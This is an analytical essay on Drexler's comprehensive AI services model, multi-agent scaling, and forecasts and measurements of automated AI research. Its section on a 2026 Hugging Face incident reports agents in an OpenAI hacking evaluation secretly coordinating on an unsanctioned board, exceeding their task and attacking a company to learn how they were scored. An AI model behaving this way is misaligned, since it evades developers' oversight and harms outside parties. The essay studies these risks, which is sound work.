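Drexler begins with where AI comes from. People produce it through research and development, which consists of fairly narrow technical jobs such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these jobs requires someone who can do everything. His argument then has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
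2. The parts of AI research that people still do themselves are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research, bit by bit.

Drexler's argument depends mostly on its first step, which he offers as a hypothesis. That is reasonable for his intended readers, since anyone who expects AGI already accepts it. Good's argument needed only a machine that excelled at designing machines, and Drexler's needs even less, because separate tools can each automate one part of the research. By 2017 researchers had software that could search for network designs and training settings, although people still had to define what it searched through. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that preceded the report, Drexler (2018) recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that one such job would always need human judgment. DeepMind then published a paper in which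 software did it better than people.

The result is recursive improvement without any single system that improves itself. A tool that designs better networks contributes to the next round of research, which produces a better tool. No component needs to understand the whole process or have the goal of continuing it.

The loop produces a growing range of services, by which Drexler means tasks that a system performs for somebody using limited time and resources. His standard example is translation. A superb translation system might need to know as much history and chemistry as any scholar, but it takes in text, puts out text and stops. It would be superintelligent at translation without pursuing any goal in the world.

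As developers add services, the range approaches what Drexler calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS), which cover everything people want done. These include the service of developing new services, which involves interpreting a client's request, asking what the client meant, suggesting a design, and then building, testing and upgrading it. A translation system can't design a rocket, but if someone asks the whole collection for a rocket and it has no rocket designer, it can make one. In his talk, Drexler said that the C in CAIS plays the role of the G in AGI. Some of the services would be agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards a goal, and he counts self-driving cars among them. In his picture, the development process can make agents without being an agent itself.

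Whether this skips AGI depends on what counts as a system. The collection as a whole could do most cognitive tasks at the median human level, so it would meet the definition. But its services would reach that level at different times, some far exceeding it before others were passable, so no single release would mark the arrival of AGI. On Drexler's account, an industry can gradually become general, and there may be no AGI event for policymakers to wait for.

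### Why Drexler calls it the shorter path

Drexler argues, mostly on engineering grounds, that this is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. A self-improving agent would need all the skills of AI research, and would also have to be tightly integrated, act independently and pursue goals. Putting the skills inside one agent does not make them simpler, and the extra requirements make the system harder to build. Anyone able to build such an agent could build its parts sooner and start benefiting from them.

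Drexler also uses timing to argue against stories in which an AI improves itself until it can seize power. In those stories, the AI becomes very good at AI development before it becomes good at, say, planning a coup, so its developers first have an excellent tool for building AI. They would presumably use it in the research they are already doing, and would have little reason to isolate it and let it rewrite itself. By the time somebody built a self-improving agent, the world would already have superintelligent services, including security services that could help contain it.

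A third strand concerns the word "intelligence," which people use both for a child's ability to learn quickly and for an expert's ability to solve hard problems. Definitions of superintelligence such as Good's and Bostrom's refer to the expert's ability, but the arguments around them often assume that the machine also learns quickly. The two abilities are easy to separate in software, where developers train a system and then release a fixed version that performs without learning. So a general learning method would not by itself produce a machine that is competent at everything, because somebody would still have to choose what to train it on and pay for the training.

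### What the services model would change for policy

If services come before general agents, Drexler expects ordinary harms such as system failures, misuse and economic disruption to arrive sooner than people think, and perhaps in a more acute form. He considers the extreme risks relatively avoidable, though he warns that they could also arise quickly. On this view, a government would do better to watch for the automation of AI research, which he suggests as the leading indicator, than for AGI. He also focuses less on what AI systems might choose to do and more on what people might do with them. Asked in 2018 whether the big technology companies could be trusted to align AI, he said he worried more about whether the companies themselves were aligned with general goals.

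AI services would also give overseers more means of control. Overseers could decide what information each component receives, how much it remembers, how much computation it uses and whether it can change, and they could have competing systems check one another's proposals. Drexler doesn't think competition would force leaders to hand over their most important decisions to AI. In his military example, commanders let AI run tactics, where speed matters, but strategy unfolds slowly enough for a system to present several plans with different trade-offs among military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion, and for people to choose between them.

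Drexler's advice to let basic research run fast with little human guidance, and to concentrate oversight on applications, looks less safe now than it did in 2019. He reasoned that better algorithms do not act on the world. But the Hugging Face incident of 2026, described below, began inside a developer's own evaluation, before any customer was involved.

Drexler offers the AI services model both as a description of where AI is going and as a recommendation. Someone could accept only the recommendation, believing that services are safer to build but that companies will build general agents anyway.

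### Tasks that do not come apart

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, published his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He is nonetheless broadly sympathetic to the claim that services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do. For a government deciding whether it can wait for AGI before acting, this concession probably matters more than his objections.

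Ngo mainly doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, built from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and he kept revising it as he went. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas would pass all that to a service for writing essays. An AI could still have parts, but developers who let training find the parts were already getting better results than those who specified them by hand. If nobody can say what each part does, calling the parts services is no more useful than calling each lobe of the brain a service. Ngo adds that people use the same faculties for most of what they do, so one system with those faculties might well be cheaper than hundreds of systems that each needed their own.

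Drexler answers that end-to-end training, in which developers adjust a whole system at once according to its final results, is a good way to produce a service. A service can also have very broad knowledge, as the translation system does. This answers the objection for tasks with a definite output, but it works less well for a task like running a company, where the right output keeps changing with the situation.

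Something also has to choose the services and combine them. Ngo points out that for large, unfamiliar tasks, this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and to carry out and monitor long plans, which makes it seem a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to do without. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. Drexler's proposal would then depend on whether an overseer built that way could compete with one that wasn't.

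In his 2019 *Book Review* of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander found its central idea natural, noting that a human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. He raised a related doubt about fields with few past examples to train on, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler accepts that this kind of service may need a fairly complete model of the world and the ability to learn on the job, and denies only that it has to be an agent. He therefore concedes most of what people mean by general intelligence, and the remaining dispute is about goals.

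Alexander asks whether training broad reasoners in simulated worlds would produce goal-directed agents by default, much as evolution did. He also asks whether a system can think well without deciding for itself what to look at, what to read and whose advice to seek. He reaches no firm conclusion.

### The pull towards agents

Even if nobody needs a general agent, people may pay for one. Alexander argued that if services get less done than an agent would, there will be pressure to build the agent, and he admitted that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed. For example, someone who wants more money has an obvious use for a system that can earn it without supervision, whereas a suite of services gives them better tools but leaves them with the work. An army that reacts more slowly than its rival has a reason to hand more control to AI. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve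 on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, which leaves the company with no reason to keep her.

Drexler replies that customers care about how good and reliable a service is, and how much money and effort it takes to use. He argues that an agent that keeps transforming itself offers them nothing extra and may be unstable, and that the people at the top will not want to give up their power. This is persuasive about self-transformation but much less so about autonomy. Few customers want an AI that rewrites itself, but many would gladly pay for one they don't have to supervise, because it would save them effort. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that it would be dangerous for narrow services to consolidate into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value, and considers this more relevant than other threats.

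### What language models did to the argument

A month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler reviewed his predictions in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology turned out to provide many different services. He took this to mean that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can fit one broad model to a role with some extra training or written instructions. He conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that packing many abilities into a single system would be too complex. He now thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that somebody would probably build them.

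That supports much of Ngo's argument, since the underlying model is the set of shared faculties he described. It also revives part of the generality premise, because when translation, programming and legal research all run on one model, a better model improves all of them at about the same time. A flaw in the model also affects all of them, which weakens the checks Drexler hoped to get from independent services criticising one another.

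Other parts of Drexler's picture have held up well. Developers still separate learning from use, and normally release a fixed version of a model. Models have acquired broad knowledge of the world without needing goals of their own. Researchers use language models to select training data and judge other models' output, automating AI research piecemeal as he described. Models can also predict fairly well what people would approve of, which he had wanted to use as a safety tool. But he also saw that they can imitate almost any character, including one that plans to conquer the world. A model's lack of goals offers less protection if anyone can prompt it to act as though it had some.

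In later essays Drexler has continued to argue against the assumption that advanced AI will have drives like a living creature's. People expect this, he argues, because every intelligence they know of evolved, and organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. He has written much less about when customers would want agents anyway, or about what happens if only a few companies can afford the largest models. One project could then end up controlling all the services. The 2019 report allows for this, since it describes automated research as compatible with both strong and weak centralisation.

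Drexler predicted the products better than the technology underneath them. People mostly use AI through task-focused services, as he predicted, but broad models came early, and many of these services depend on them.

### Generality as a property of a network

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take up Drexler's idea of distributed ability but do not assume that anyone designs the whole system. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, which is a higher bar than the median-human definition. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that this level of ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents.

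They illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. The group can do financial analysis, though no single agent in it can. One well-equipped agent could now do all four jobs, so the example is better at explaining how such a group works than at showing that one is needed.

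Their economic argument is stronger. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. This pressure opposes the one that Ngo and Alexander describe, but both could operate at once. A customer may want to deal with a single agent and not care how many cheaper agents it uses.

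How quickly such a network grows would depend on how easy it is to connect agents. Companies are already introducing shared protocols that let agents find and use tools and one another. The network would stay sparse if connecting agents remained difficult, but if it became nearly effortless, Tomašev and colleagues think the network could become more complex faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. General ability might accumulate slowly, or it might appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up the work, in which case AGI would arrive without anyone having trained a new model.

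Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired human experts for narrow jobs while setting the objectives itself. They acknowledge that including people arguably makes the idea trivial, because a group with people in it can already do whatever people can do.

Testing one model at a time would not reveal any of this. The paper suggests looking instead for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a broad enough range of subjects. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, and watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They would need to see the whole network to do that, and each company normally sees only its own part. For anyone using AGI as a signal to act, the delay *r*, the time it takes people to agree that AGI has arrived, could therefore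 be very long. If the change is gradual, as the paper suggests it may be, there might never be a date to agree on.

They propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The markets would be insulated from the open internet and from real financial systems, and people would check an agent's output before it had effects outside. These protections are preparation for a hypothesis that they acknowledge concerns future networks more than present ones. *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (Williams, 2025), a more speculative preprint by an independent researcher, claims that the world will be irreversibly locked into competition if AGI comes first, or into cooperation if decentralised collective intelligence does.

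### What extra agents add

The patchwork hypothesis and the collective pathway in the report by Genewein and colleagues both depend on groups of agents being much more capable than their members. In experiments so far, groups have achieved this on some tasks but done worse than a single agent on others.

Kim, Gu and colleagues ran the most careful comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from three companies and giving single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Teams did best on financial analysis that could be divided into separate parts, where they outperformed a single agent by as much as 80.8%. On planning problems in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by as much as 70%.

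Teams can do worse than a single agent because their members have to compress what they know into messages, and because mistakes spread. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and the system merged their results, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent could get more than 45% of a task right. Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in results, though it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back.

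That 45% ceiling is only a limited objection to the collective route to superintelligence, because the problems that matter on this route are ones that a single agent usually fails, which puts them below the ceiling. Kim and colleagues also gave teams and single agents equal budgets, so they measured whether a team is a better way to use a fixed amount of computation, whereas a company with plenty of spare computation wants to know whether using more of it to run more agents still helps.

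However, weak agents do not seem to benefit from working in teams. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies teams whose members all run the same model. With small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, performance only got worse as the team grew. With models about ten times larger, performance on reasoning tasks fell sharply once teams grew past the best size, while performance on knowledge-based tasks held up better in larger teams. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) covers several studies in which teams did best with three or four agents, and one in which simple sampling and voting brought small, steady gains up to 40 agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites further cases in which gains levelled off or reversed.

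Some of the limit comes from the task and would apply to any workers. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the greatest possible speedup when *n* workers share a job and a fraction *p* of it can run in parallel:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

| Share of the job that can run in parallel | 10 agents | 100 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
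| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.22 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares this law's predictions with the performance of agent teams that wrote software libraries, built data pipelines and drew graphics. Highly parallel jobs generally gained more from extra agents, as the law predicts, though the results varied with the model. If half of a research project must be done in sequence, a million agents can at best halve the time it takes. They could still produce a better result in that time, which the law does not measure.

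*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do AI research, fits a formula in which performance rises with the logarithm of the number of agents and the logarithm of the time they have. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 agents to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. But the researchers chose a formula with built-in diminishing returns and a perfect score as its limit, so a good fit is weak evidence of what would happen with far more agents than they ran.

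The largest collectives are much bigger than any in these experiments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The group that produced the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the group contributed. Human researchers also chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between groups and passed on insights. For controlled evidence at a larger scale than these experiments, the paper cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which used teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks. Scores kept rising as the teams grew, but by less each time.

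### A hundred attempts at a hard problem

A group can also succeed without any teamwork, by trying many times. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and *n* attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% success rate and 100 attempts, that is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An agent that nearly always fails has become a group that usually contains a success, and no member has got any better.

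The group then has to find a correct answer. Picking one of the 100 at random brings the chance of being right back to 2%. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of incorrect ones. On average, two correct answers and about five incorrect ones will pass, so an accepted answer is right only about 29% of the time. If the checker accepts only 0.1% of incorrect answers, about 95% of accepted answers are right. A proof checker may come close to that, but where results are hard to check, a hundred attempts mostly give the group more answers to debate.

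The 87% also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 copies amount to only 10 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success drops to 18%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team add independent evidence. Its scaling exponent β is near zero when the team has hit a ceiling and positive when more agents would still add something. Using different models could raise the number of independent attempts, which is one reason Drexler's varied services might outperform identical copies.

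Repeated attempts don't help with a problem that the model cannot solve at all, and they help little when success is very unlikely. If the chance of success is one in a million, 100 attempts raise it to about one in ten thousand. To get further, agents would have to build on one another's partial results, and in the studies of real teams, how well this worked depended heavily on the task.

### The Hugging Face incident

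In July 2026 a large number of agents coordinated without anyone having planned it. OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation in which the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they communicated, and many took part in an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, after working at OpenAI for a total of six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary with the same title, puts the number of agents using an unsanctioned message board at about 1,200. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 of them joined the attack.

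This is good evidence that agents can organise themselves on a large scale against their developer's intentions, but not that they are superintelligent. Human hackers break into companies too, and the number of agents doesn't show how much each one contributed, since hundreds may have repeated one another's work. The agents also seem to have had a narrow purpose, which was to understand how the evaluation scored them. Even this account of their purpose is a reconstruction, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

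The incident counts against one of Drexler's reasons for optimism. He expected that optimising a component for a bounded task would leave it no spare capacity for anything else. These agents had a bounded task, but they went well outside it in pursuit of a good score. Drexler did foresee that some combinations of bounded components would behave unexpectedly, and he hoped developers would learn which ones to avoid. The incident fits better with the warning from Tomašev and colleagues that groups of agents might do harm in ways nobody could predict from the agents individually. But their patchwork AGI is a network of specialists with complementary skills, spread across many owners, whereas these agents all belonged to one company and were in the same evaluation.

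### One system or one project

The single-system premise holds that the change will happen in one system or one project. The evidence counts much more strongly against one system than against one project. Useful ability already comes from many copies of a model working at once, and the Navier–Stokes proof came from a group of thousands. But that group belonged to one company, which supplied the computers and the researchers who directed the work. This arrangement is closer to Hanson's UberTool, an imaginary firm that improves a whole set of tools and keeps the gains to itself, than to Bostrom's lone superintelligence or an open market of services.

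It is fairly good news for regulators if the most capable groups of agents run inside a few companies, because regulators can ask those companies how many agents they run together, what the agents can access, and who can stop them. If capability comes to depend on agents from thousands of firms, no single company will have the answers, and rules for the market itself, like those Tomašev and colleagues propose, will become more important.

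In both cases, a test of one copy can be badly misleading. Suppose a safety rule applies once a model can complete some dangerous task half the time. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts falls far below that threshold. But a company that runs this model in 100 independent attempts, and can reliably recognise a success, has an 87% chance of completing the task at least once without breaking the rule.

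## Automated AI research as the trigger

A company that can run thousands of copies of a model will probably use many of them on its own research. Many forecasters now think AI that can do AI research is a more important milestone than AGI, whether or not it can do much else, because it would bring every later stage closer. Good's argument already suggested this, since his machine only had to be good at designing machines. Good had nothing to measure, but AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and in November 2026 an outside group estimated how much this was speeding up one company.

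If the forecasters are right, the systems that start self-improvement may not be general, so the premise that general systems build better ones needs rewording.

### The milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known forecast of this kind. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. In early 2026, Agent-1 speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. Agent-2 triples the pace about a year later, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The forecasters called this roughly their median guess and thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

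Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, still updates its forecasts, which now use slightly different milestones from the scenario's. In order, the main ones are:

- Automated coder: AI so useful for programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.
- Superhuman AI researcher: AI that does the whole job of the best human AI researchers, including choosing which experiments to run, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
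- Top-expert-dominating AI: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence: AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

The group uses "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI, so in its forecast AGI comes after AI has taken over AI research. The forecast has no milestone for AGI in the sense of AI that matches a median human. Such AI could arrive before or after the automated coder without changing any of the later dates, because no step in the forecast depends on it.

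In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo thinks it would arrive in early 2028 at 60%. His colleague Brendan Halstead is less confident, giving a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which is a version of Chalmers's "absent defeaters" condition.

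The simplest version of the group's method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that this factor is 2 today, expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028 for an automated coder.

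But nobody knows today's uplift very well. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. Starting the same calculation from 1.04 requires almost nine doublings and gives 2030.

### When faster research speeds itself up

An automated coder would speed up development of the next model, but that alone wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

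Suppose AI does all the research and the company's hardware stays fixed. Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work the company gets from its computers, and let *C* be all the research done so far. A simple growth model says

S = k × C^λ

where *k* is a constant and λ (lambda) is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Because AI does the research, each doubling of *S* also doubles the speed of research. But each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/λ) times as much research as the one before. So

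next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/λ) ÷ 2

| λ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 10.2 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| 2.6 | 12 months | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than 1, so that each doubling of research yields more than one doubling of efficiency. If λ is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work and keeps getting better at it. Chalmers had the same worry about diminishing returns, but λ is something people can try to measure.

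In the bottom row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into less than three years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They note that in real systems frictions normally slow this growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. The model therefore offers some evidence about whether progress will speed up at first, but not about where it will stop.

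Dividing the yearly doublings of software efficiency by the yearly doublings of cumulative research gives an estimate of λ. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year (1.6 doublings), or sixfold (2.6 doublings) on the higher estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. λ is therefore 1.6 or 2.6 if cumulative research has doubled each year, and 0.8 or 1.3 if it has quadrupled.

Most of those values are above 1, but they depend on what counts as research. Someone who counts only researchers' working hours will get slow growth in research and a high λ. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so someone who thinks progress comes mainly from large experiments would use a growth rate closer to that and get a much lower λ. This is hard to settle from the data, because companies hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time.

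Research could also speed up without λ being above 1. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Much of the growth in AI labour comes from building more computers. Once AI labour rivals human labour, total research effort will grow at a rate much closer to that of AI labour, and they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This requires AI that can substitute for researchers, because even a huge supply of labour that can do only part of the job would add much less.

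### The shortage of computers, and Thorstad's criticism

The usual objection to a software-driven explosion is that researchers have to test ideas about AI by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing the same computers can't run a million times as many experiments. If thinking and computing matter equally, so that doubling both doubles research progress but doubling only one raises it by about 41%, then λ has to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate on fixed hardware. Only the highest of the four estimates above exceeds 2.

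One reply is that better software lets experiments use less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. Another is that AI could become better at choosing experiments, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. In August the group also moved closer to the objection by adding to its model the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead went further and gave a 25% chance that unforeseen delays would stretch the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI to at least six months.

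The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues more broadly that it is extraordinary to claim growth will keep accelerating over a long period, and that defenders of this claim have offered far too little evidence for it. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures, and a process with many parts is eventually limited by whichever part nobody can improve. Chips and energy have physical limits. Even if computing power keeps growing exponentially, intelligence may not, since exponential increases in computation have produced only roughly linear improvements in fields such as chess and weather forecasting.

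In the growth model, Thorstad's objections are reasons to expect λ to fall as *S* rises, whereas the table holds it constant. He is probably right that nobody has shown λ would stay above 1 all the way to superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. His criticism has less force against a short burst of growth. Three doublings in a year would multiply the useful work a company gets from its computers by eight, which would be a problem for an unprepared government even if growth stopped before the tenth doubling.

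### The last fifth of the work

The growth model assumed that AI does all the research. Amdahl's law, which limits how much a team of agents can speed up a job, also shows what happens when AI does only part of it. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and people do the rest at their old speed,

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With AI working 100 times faster than people:

| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed | Share of total time spent on the human part |
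|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 99% |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 96% |
| 95% | 17 times | 84% |
| 99% | 50 times | 50% |
| 100% | 100 times | 0% |

When AI does 80% of the work, making it faster hardly helps, since even an infinitely fast AI would only raise the overall speed to 5 times the original. Increasing AI's share from 80% to 95% more than triples the overall speed. So the last tasks to be automated matter more than their share of the work suggests, and those tasks are the hardest for AI.

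But AI can greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it, since automating half the work is enough to double the speed. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for leaving this possibility out of its argument.

How general would an AI have to be to do the last fifth? Some of what is left is technical. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, describes the current division of labour in its November 2026 *Technical primer*. AI agents write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

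Setting priorities for AI research takes good judgement about AI research, but not obviously about anything else. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. If that result also holds for tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly, a fairly narrow system might do most of the last fifth.

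Other parts, such as sticking to a plan for months and reporting failures honestly, look much more like general intelligence. Halstead thinks it plausible that the bottleneck for the automated coder will be "epistemics and alignment" rather than technical skill.

If people don't trust an AI enough to leave its work unchecked, the checking stays in the human share however good the AI is. This has already happened with code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law.

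### How much research AI already does

Anthropic rates its research work on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

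The rise is striking, but Anthropic compiled the figure from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries risks. The figure also measures the share of work Claude leads, which can differ from its share of the progress. If Claude did that 26% a hundred times faster than people and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times faster. Any larger gain would have to come mostly from the work people and AI do together.

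OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The agents still fail at most day-long tasks without human help, but they can be very useful to a researcher who provides it.

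OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This trade resembles the AI Futures Project's test for an automated coder, in which the company would give up all its software engineers. However, teams include people other than software engineers, and the survey question was hypothetical.

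AI has done worst at inventing new methods. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models could reproduce about 20% of published results on the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. That benchmark supplies the original code and data. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a harder test, asking agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's gains. The test covered only one technique, and newer models may do better.

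### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of those figures shows whether AI progress has sped up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, sets a threshold for such a speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

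Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim. Researchers spent eleven weeks with internal test scores, training data and staff, and published their findings in November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main evidence was a capability index that combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, that year's progress would have taken about two years.

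Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's wider overall range, 1.3 to 3, and its best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Investigators ruled out faster growth in training computation. They thought a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long.

If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then without AI Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raises that to 1.9, a gain of about 60%. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Both figures could be roughly right if the twelvefold gain applies to about 40% of what determines the company's progress and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, goes no faster. People also probably overestimate how much AI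 helps them.

The amount of code written also overstates the gain. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code, and that the company said this exaggerates the rise in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, offers a possible explanation. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code still needs the usual amount of that other work, then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that, now that code takes less effort, people are using it for things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as testing more ideas that turn out not to work. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

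A serious weakness of the assessment is that outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the work and was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position gains from appearing close to an intelligence explosion. But the same finding also brings safety obligations under Anthropic's own policy, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions mattered.

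Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of the conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but that development could by default accelerate further.

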